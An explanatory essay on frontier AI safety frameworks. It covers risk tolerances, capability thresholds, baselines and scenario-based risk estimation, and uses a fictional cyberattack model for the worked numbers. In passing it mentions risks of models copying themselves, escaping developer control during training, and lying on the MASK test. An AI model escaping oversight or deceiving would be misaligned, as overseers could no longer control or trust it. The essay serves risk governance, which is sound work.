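# Setting risk thresholds for frontier AI and showing that risk stays within a stated tolerance

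## Risk tolerance, thresholds and residual risk: the background

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Most frameworks reserve "severe" for mass casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and leave bias, misinformation and privacy to other company policies. The usual concerns are that a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, help attackers break into critical infrastructure, or act autonomously in ways its developer did not intend.

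Every frontier AI safety framework has to specify when a model becomes dangerous enough that the developer must do something different, and a threshold settles this in advance. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls thresholds an essential element of these frameworks. Much of a threshold's value comes from setting it early. A company that first asks how much risk it can accept when a finished model is waiting for release has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts protection against this kind of motivated reasoning among the main arguments for setting a limit on risk beforehand.

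### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach Level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level brought stricter security and stricter conditions for release, and Anthropic committed to pause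 training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. It conceded that the scheme had an element of "building the airplane while flying it", and left the definition of Level 4 for later.

A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what such a policy needs: limits, protections, evaluations, a planned response and a way for outsiders to check that the company follows it. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it wasn't sure that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

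OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 with a different design. OpenAI would score each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

Governments then took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, they would state the thresholds at which a severe risk, without adequate safeguards, becomes intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that exceed them. They also promised to continue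 with a model only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards was below their thresholds, and not to develop or release it at all if no safeguards could achieve that.

The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies have said less about how they chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not said how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also tells firms to provide a rationale for the thresholds they choose.

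Part of the trouble is that "threshold" can mean a limit on risk or a limit on capability, which need different names. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company can therefore comply by listing worrying capabilities, without ever saying how much risk it accepts. But the same text requires the remaining risk to stay below the threshold. This makes little sense if the threshold is a capability, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers lowers the risk without changing the model's underlying capability.

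### The terms, with a bridge as the example

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows safety standards in defining it this way. General business standards define risk more broadly, to include opportunities. Severity can be expressed as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a defined event, such as a successful attack on a power grid. Probability needs a time period, because a 1% chance of a harm per year is a much larger risk than a 1% chance of the same harm per decade.

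Suppose a road authority accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a bridge will collapse (the numbers here are invented). This limit is its risk tolerance. Engineers work out that ordinary traffic stays within the limit as long as no truck weighs more than 20 tonnes. If the authority let 30-tonne trucks cross without adding safeguards, the chance of collapse would rise to 1 in 5,000 per year. Risk managers call this the inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards.

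The authority wants to allow the 30-tonne trucks, so it orders inspections. Assume that every collapse starts with a crack that an inspector could find. Inspections that catch 95% of dangerous cracks in time leave one twentieth of the risk, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which is exactly the tolerance. The inspections must therefore catch at least 95%. Suppose they catch 96% in practice. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is then 1 in 125,000 per year. This is within the tolerance, so the trucks may cross.

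In AI, the capability threshold corresponds to the load limit. It is a measurable level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. The mitigation objective corresponds to the inspection standard, and is the measurable standard those safeguards must meet. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a fictional example built on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for language models. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, its developer must protect it at "security level 3", a grade on a published scale of defences against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

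| Term | The bridge | The example from Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Chance of collapse of at most 1 in 100,000 per year | Less than 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage |
| Capability threshold | Trucks over 20 tonnes | 60% on Cybench |
| Mitigation objective | Inspections catch 95% of dangerous cracks | Security level 3 |
| Residual risk | 1 in 125,000 per year, with the inspections | The chance of that damage with the security in place |

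Koessler and colleagues call the tolerance a "risk threshold". Campos and colleagues call the capability threshold a key risk indicator (KRI) threshold and the mitigation objective a key control indicator (KCI) threshold.

Campos and colleagues also point out that any two of tolerance, capability threshold and mitigation objective determine the third. In the bridge example, if the authority wants to allow 40-tonne trucks, and these would raise the unprotected risk to 1 in 1,000, then inspections must catch 99% of the cracks. If inspectors can't do better than 95%, the authority must keep the heavier trucks off or openly accept more risk. Campos and colleagues think frontier AI developers mostly face this second situation. Developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so the model's capability is the main thing they can still adjust.

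The comparison makes AI capabilities look easier to measure than they are. Weight is a single quantity that any weighbridge can measure, but a benchmark score is only a stand-in for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

### The chain of reasoning

Put in order, the argument that a model is safe enough has seven steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The developer states its risk tolerance: a harm, a probability and a period. If one of these is missing, there is nothing to compare an estimate with. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the release of a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model meets that.

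2. Specialists write risk scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how the model could contribute to the harm. The chain breaks at the scenario that nobody thought of. A bridge inspector who looks only for cracks learns nothing about floods.

3. From the scenarios, the developer derives a capability threshold, the point at which the risk without safeguards would exceed the tolerance. This link depends on a test that tracks the real ability. It breaks if testers get less out of a model than a determined attacker would, or if the threshold is too vague to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a sensible check: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

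4. The developer sets the mitigation objective. A poorly chosen measure will undo this step, for example a filter's success rate against old attacks when the real attackers use new ones. It can also happen that no available safeguard meets the objective. Campos and colleagues would then put development on hold.

5. Someone estimates the residual risk by going through the scenarios again with the safeguards in place. Much of this rests on expert judgement, and it fails when the experts' numbers have no evidence behind them. It also fails when the calculation treats two safeguards as independent although a single trick defeats both.

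6. The developer compares the estimate with the tolerance. This looks like simple arithmetic, but the estimate may be a range with the limit somewhere inside it. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

7. The developer writes down the justification, so that others can retrace it; the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law now ask for parts of this. A document that reports the conclusion and leaves out the reasons for the numbers gives a reader nothing to check.

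Researchers disagree about how far this chain can be relied on. Campos and colleagues want it to start from an explicit, quantitative tolerance, though they concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given mitigation objective keeps risk below the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues regard estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to decide anything alone. They would use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base actual decisions mainly on those thresholds. This is probably more workable for now, but a capability threshold derived from an unreliable risk estimate is itself unreliable, and the uncertainty is harder to see once the threshold has become a test score.

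Both groups want to make a risk limit "operational", meaning that staff can measure against it and act on the result in day-to-day decisions. For example, they can run a test, compare the score with a set number, and decide whether to hold the release. This sense is unrelated to "operational risk" in banking, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

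### Why AI is harder than aviation or nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators routinely work with numerical risk limits, and engineers can show that a design meets them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why AI developers can't simply copy this method.

Nuclear engineers often estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components such as pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes to which AI models contributed, so the numbers in AI risk estimates, if there are any, often come from experts.

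Aviation safety deals mainly with unintentional failures, such as metal fatigue, which don't adapt to inspections. AI frameworks focus much more on deliberate misuse, and people whose requests a model refuses will rephrase them, split them into harmless-looking parts or tell others what worked. A safeguard that stopped 96% of attempts in last month's test may therefore stop far fewer today, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

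The models also change between assessments. Developers cannot fully predict which abilities will appear when they train a larger model. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to each new model of car having some chance of spontaneously acquiring a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. Abilities can keep growing after training, since better prompts and new tools can draw more out of the same model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting any ability that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

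Moreover, an aircraft endangers people mainly in flight, while Campos and colleagues argue that a model could escape its developer's control during training, before anyone has decided to release it. They therefore want developers to repeat the capability tests throughout training and after release, both at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power behind the model grows by a set amount.

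## Stating a risk tolerance

A fictional AI developer is writing its framework and worries most about cyberattacks. It decides that its models may add at most a 1% chance per year of an AI-assisted cyberattack costing more than $500 million. These numbers come from the Cybench example that Campos and colleagues invented. To set this limit, the developer had to choose a type of harm, its severity, its probability, a time period, and a baseline for comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' published frameworks and found none that set a limit combining probability and severity.

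### Three forms of limit

Campos and colleagues prefer a fully numerical tolerance, which gives a probability and a severity per unit of time. The fictional developer's limit has this form. It allows a model with an estimated added risk of 0.8% per year and forbids one with 1.2%, no matter how useful that model is.

A tolerance defined as the product of probability and severity needs some care. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 0.001% chance of losing $500 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million, but few governments would find them equally acceptable. For deaths, regulators usually set several pairs of severity and maximum probability, with a lower probability for larger accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues describe, the permitted probability is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills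 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The fictional developer has only one pair, so the same limit applies to a $600 million attack and a $60 billion attack. A more careful developer would add a second, much lower probability for the larger attack.

When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a probability limit on a harm described in words. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This wording leaves unclear whether an hour's outage at one substation counts as damage. If it does, it falls under the same limit as a national blackout. The description has to be precise enough that two people would classify the same event the same way.

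Many frameworks describe an outcome to prevent but give no probability. Someone then decides, for each model, what chance of that outcome is small enough to ignore, and that unwritten number is the real tolerance. No company applies such a statement literally, which would forbid every model that could conceivably contribute to the outcome, including most useful ones.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators do it

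The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. In a 1988 circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. The unit also matters, because a limit per flight hour allows more accidents per year as traffic grows, whereas the fictional developer's yearly limit stays the same however many people use its models.

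Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators use two limits. A plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per year. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefit. This principle, called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), goes back to a British law of 1974. Critics find it vague, but a single limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once the limit is met. If the limit is 1% and the estimated risk is 0.9%, the developer has no reason to add even a very cheap safeguard, which ALARP would require.

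The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from public health and worked back to quantities that engineers can calculate. Its safety goals, adopted in 1986 after a trial version in 1983, compare the risks from a nuclear plant with risks people already face. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

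Neither goal is much use to an engineer at the plant, because an estimate of deaths depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore also uses two surrogates, meaning stand-ins that are easier to estimate. Core damage frequency is the chance per year that the reactor's fuel overheats and suffers severe damage. Large early release frequency is the chance per year that a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The NRC's benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. In a 2007 study on licensing future reactors (NUREG-1860), its staff showed why plants that meet these benchmarks should also meet the health goals:

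| Step | Prompt death, within 1 mile | Fatal cancer, within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from all other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health goal: 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Surrogate and its benchmark | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the event kills a given resident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk (benchmark × chance) | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

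Both results are below the health goals, by a factor of nearly two for prompt deaths and five for cancer. The 3% and 0.4% chances connect the surrogates to the goals, and they came from detailed models of how reactor accidents unfold. An AI developer that wants to replace "chance of a $500 million attack" with a test score needs a similar number to connect the two, but so far it has no comparable models to derive one from.

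The NRC mainly uses its goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues call this an indirect use of a risk limit, because the limit shapes the rules that govern individual decisions.

Other industries offer less help with choosing the number itself. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. As a result, many use the same limit for the risk to an individual, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. They don't agree in this way on large accidents, which are the kind of event AI frameworks deal with. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A developer could therefore find a respectable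 precedent for almost any limit it chose.

Weighing risks against benefits is also harder for AI. Maritime regulators followed aviation's example in working out how much benefit to society would justify the risk of one death, and they used company revenue to measure that benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because much of the value of a scientific advance goes to people outside the company whose model helped make it.

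### The case for and against risk limits in AI

Koessler and colleagues favour limits on risk for several reasons beyond protection against motivated reasoning. A risk limit concerns the harm itself, while a capability threshold may track an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk limits also let a company compare different dangers in the same unit. If its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons correspond to very different expected numbers of deaths, the company is probably misallocating its safety budget. A regulator that sets a risk limit can also leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which is useful while the best safeguards are still changing.

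The main objection is that the risk estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and how. Koessler and colleagues accept the objection and want companies and regulators to improve the estimates by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Dropping the risk limit wouldn't avoid the problem, since anyone who sets a capability threshold assumes that the risk below it is acceptable.

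Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a supplier to foresee or answer for. The reply is to define which effects count. A limit could cover harm that comes directly from the model or from people misusing it, but not, for example, harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a limit is strongest where a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company further down the supply chain can be held responsible. A major cyberattack by someone using the developer's own chatbot would be such a case.

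Companies might also produce estimates that are conveniently low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and dividing the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, separate assessors could each estimate a model's effect on one stage, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, without seeing the total. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total. It does less to prevent bias in the choice of assessors and stages if the company makes that choice.

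Finally, setting a limit requires deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when evidence is limited, and people disagree deeply about all three. But companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model, and a written limit at least lets others see the answer and object to it. This reply seems to me the most convincing.

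Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, which is close to the NRC's indirect use. They point out that companies currently seem to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defences may improve. A company could also compare its risk estimate with the limit directly. An estimate above the limit might trigger a report to the board or the regulator, or an extra round of tests, instead of an automatic ban.

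They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. Such an exception is hard to avoid while estimates are so poor. But a company under pressure to release will nearly always be able to cite one of those reasons, which weakens the protection against motivated reasoning. It would be safer if the company had to publish the estimate and its reasons for overriding it.

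### What developers state

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The dollar figure in the Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

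The lower figures closely match those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The copy on the legal website Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The act uses "foreseeable and material" instead of a numerical probability.

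xAI has changed its wording more than once. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, focused on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) brought in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The June 2026 edition, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), describes how several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control, could harm public health, security or fundamental rights.

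Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists the outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". It gives no amount for the loss.

| Document | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
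| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| Meta, version 2 | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Model could "substantially contribute" |

The right-hand column contains no numbers. OpenAI comes closest, since it reports estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But its account of that decision doesn't give the probability at which it would refuse, so readers can't tell whether it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an incident with 50 deaths. The blog post *OpenAI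 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the company's safeguards.

The stated severities are still useful because they determine which dangers a framework covers. A company that counts 50 deaths as severe has to examine many more scenarios than one that counts only thousands of deaths as severe.

Some companies have no harm-based limit for loss of control. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a "risk acceptance criterion" that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Even if MASK were a good test, the score could only be a capability or behaviour threshold, and xAI would still need a tolerance to explain why half is acceptable. Google DeepMind was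 more open about the gap. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that it did not attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to its misalignment thresholds because they were exploratory.

### Added to what?

Criminals carried out expensive cyberattacks long before language models existed, so the fictional developer can't promise to keep the total chance of one below 1%. It can only limit how much its models add to that chance. Koessler and colleagues recommend this marginal approach for existing dangers that AI makes worse. A new kind of danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract.

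They also want companies to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the fictional developer's limit, "1%" means one percentage point. If the chance of a $500 million attack would otherwise be 4% per year, the limit allows the models to raise it to 5%. A 1% relative increase, to 4.04%, would use only a small part of that allowance.

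The developer still has to choose the baseline. It could compare its models with the tools attackers had on a fixed date, or use a moving baseline and compare each new model with whatever is available when it comes out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed date gives a stable standard, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are less careful, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where many small increases, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large one.

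Suppose the fictional developer releases a new model every year, and each adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a $500 million attack. Every release stays within the one-point limit if the developer measures the increase from the previous model. But if it measures from a fixed date before the first release, the second release breaks the limit by bringing the total increase to 1.6 points, and by the fifth the total is 4 points, four times the limit.

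The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", resembles a moving baseline. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it allows a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new train replaces an old one, since the risk can only stay level or fall. It works less well for a new AI model, which often joins the models already in use. GAMAB also allows no increase in risk, whereas a marginal limit allows a small one with each new model.

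Companies use different baselines. To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025, used currently available tools and models, including those anyone can download. At that time, Meta also counted other frontier models as existing tools. Under the new version of its framework, Meta considers whether an outcome is possible with existing resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". This is an improvement because a competitor's release no longer makes Meta's own model look harmless by comparison.

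Several companies have allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor doesn't have equivalent ones. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the company must rigorously confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy, as it stood in mid-2025, had a similar clause that also applied when a competitor was only "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without such measures. Anthropic promised to remain more conservative than the other company and to push for regulation. Google made its adoption of some measures depend on whether others in the field did the same.

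The sensible argument for these clauses is that if attackers can already get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model will prevent few attacks, and the careful company will lose customers for little benefit. But every company can make this argument. Suppose two companies have equally capable, unprotected models, and either model alone would raise the chance of a major attack by 3 percentage points. Withdrawing one would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though the two together have added 3 points. Neither model would count as a cause under the usual legal test, which is whether the harm would have happened without it.

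Anticipating what competitors will do makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A clause that applies before a competitor has crossed the threshold comes close to counting expected models in this way.

With a fixed baseline, both companies in the example would have to report the full 3 points and stop. This overstates what either could achieve alone and may hurt them commercially, but it keeps the limit tied to the danger people face. A company that thinks it can't accept a fixed baseline could publish both figures, so readers can see how much the overall risk has changed.

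### Who sets the limit, and what it covers

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI-assisted attack are not the company's customers or shareholders, so the company has weak incentives to choose a limit that suits them and no mandate to choose one for them. Campos and colleagues agree, and point out that in aviation the government sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, accepts that the final decision requires broad public debate.

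Companies will keep setting their own limits until a regulator acts. Campos and colleagues ask companies to consult the public and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had documented a process for setting its tolerance.

A regulator would also have the advantage of being able to look at all companies together. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, not the risk it will accept from each company. If ten companies each added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $500 million attack, the total would be about ten points, or roughly one extra attack every decade. A limit for each model is even weaker than a limit for each company, because a company can add to the total by releasing more models. Someone therefore has to divide the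 society-wide tolerance among companies, which no single company can do on its own, and each company then has to divide its share among its models and the different risks they pose.

The fictional developer has no regulator to tell it its share. It decides that, in any year, all its models together may add at most one percentage point to the chance that a cyberattack somewhere in the world costs more than $500 million, compared with a world in which attackers had only the tools available on 1 January 2026. The limit covers the whole company so that the developer can't raise it by splitting one model into several. It includes attacks anywhere in the world because people can use the models from almost anywhere.

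## Using scenarios to estimate risk

The fictional developer wants to know whether its newest model would exceed its one-point limit. It first estimates how much the model would add to the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack if attackers could use the model without restrictions. To do this, the developer describes how such an attack would unfold, estimates the chance of success at each step, and combines the estimates. Campos and colleagues call this risk modelling.

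### From a harm to a number

The tolerance already defines the harm, so the developer begins by listing who could cause it and how. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario by its attacker, target and method. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers, targets include data-rich companies and critical infrastructure, and methods include phishing and ransomware. The report comes from SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues.

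Combining every attacker with every target and method gives far more scenarios than anyone could study, so Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common. They dropped unrealistic ones (hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure), near-duplicates, and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine scenarios. Leaving out attacks where AI seems unhelpful saves a lot of work, but it means guessing in advance part of what the scenarios are meant to estimate. Even so, Murray and colleagues did more than most organisations, which don't systematically list misuse scenarios at all, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

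Each scenario must represent a family of similar attacks. If a developer describes an attack on one logistics company, it must also count attempts on similar companies in that scenario or give them their own scenarios. Otherwise, the more precisely it describes the attack, the lower its estimate of total risk will be.

The developer then breaks the scenario into steps. Murray and colleagues include a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. If something merely helps the attacker, such as good research on the victim, they account for it by raising the chance of success at other steps.

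In the fictional developer's scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company's network, reaches the central systems and their backups, and disables them for long enough to cause more than $500 million in damage. The numbers below are also fictional. As in the tolerance, "without the model" means with the tools available on 1 January 2026.

| | Without the model | With the unrestricted model |
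|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then reaching the central systems | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then causing over $500 million in damage | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The general formula is:

R = Σ (N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

R is the expected number of harmful events per year. N is the number of attempts per year in one scenario, the p's are the chances of success at each step, and Σ is the sum over all scenarios. The model's contribution is R with the model minus R without it, which here is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 events per year. Multiplying each scenario's result by the average damage per successful attack gives the expected damage in dollars.

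An expected 0.12 attacks per year is not the same as a 12% chance of an attack, because some years could have two. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 11.4% with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. The two measures are close enough at this scale that the developer can treat the increase of 0.10 expected attacks as roughly ten percentage points, which is about ten times its tolerance. The developer therefore can't release the model without safeguards.

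The model at most doubles the chance of success at any single step, but it makes the whole attack six times as likely to succeed (1.5 × 2 × 2). A developer that looked at each step separately might consider each increase modest.

The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays at ten a year. A useful model could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of attacks would rise to 0.24, and the model would account for 0.22 of that. The developer should estimate the number of attempts with and without the model, as it does for the steps.

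### Trees, networks and simulation

An event tree starts from an initial event and branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. In the example, the initial event is an attempted attack, and the first branching separates attempts that get into the network from those that don't. The multiplication in the table follows only the path on which every step succeeds, but the tree also shows the other outcomes. With the model, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 11%, of attempts reach the central systems but cause less than $500 million in damage. A developer with a second limit for smaller attacks would need that number too.

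A fault tree works backward from the harm to its possible causes and joins them with AND and OR. The attacker must break in AND reach the central systems AND paralyse them. There may be several ways to break in, such as with a stolen password OR through a flaw in the company's software. If these work independently with probabilities 0.12 and 0.09, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 0.12 + 0.09 − 0.12 × 0.09, or about 0.2. The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both would work. Murray and colleagues separately treat attackers who can try only one route. In this example, such an attacker would get in with probability 0.12 at best.

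Event trees are good at showing what follows from a known starting event, while fault trees help find routes to harm that the analyst had overlooked. Campos and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, as nuclear and aviation engineers do in probabilistic risk assessment.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it influences. It is useful when one cause affects several steps. Weak defences, for example, make it easier both to break into a network and to move around inside it. In SaferAI's risk models, arrows run from the AI model's benchmark score to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the damage. An analyst can change the score and see how the estimated total risk changes, including for AI models nobody has built yet.

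Monte Carlo simulation deals with uncertainty about the inputs. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a spread of totals instead of a single number.

Uncertainty about a step's probability matters even to someone who only wants one number. Suppose the developer thinks that the last step's probability with the model is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.08 or 0.2. The expected number of attacks is then 0.024, 0.096 or 0.24, which averages to 0.12. Using only the middle value would give 0.096 and understate the risk by a fifth. This calculation is easy to do by hand for one uncertain step, but not for ten with continuous ranges.

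Murray and colleagues also cite evidence that experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which can differ a lot from the mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. The fictional developer's ten attempts could be the mean of a distribution with a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 8 and a highest value of 23.

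### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario gives the scenario's probability only if each one is the chance of success given that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. If the developer instead uses the average chance across all attackers, the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose five of the ten attempts come from skilled groups, whose chances at the three steps are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other five come from groups with no chance at any step. The averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, as in the table's first column. Multiplying these averages together and by the ten attempts gives 0.02 expected attacks per year. But the five skilled attempts each succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016, which gives 0.08 attacks per year, four times as many. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because any group that gets through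 the first step must be skilled, and therefore has a 0.4 chance at the second and a 0.1 chance at the third. The correct calculation is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.08.

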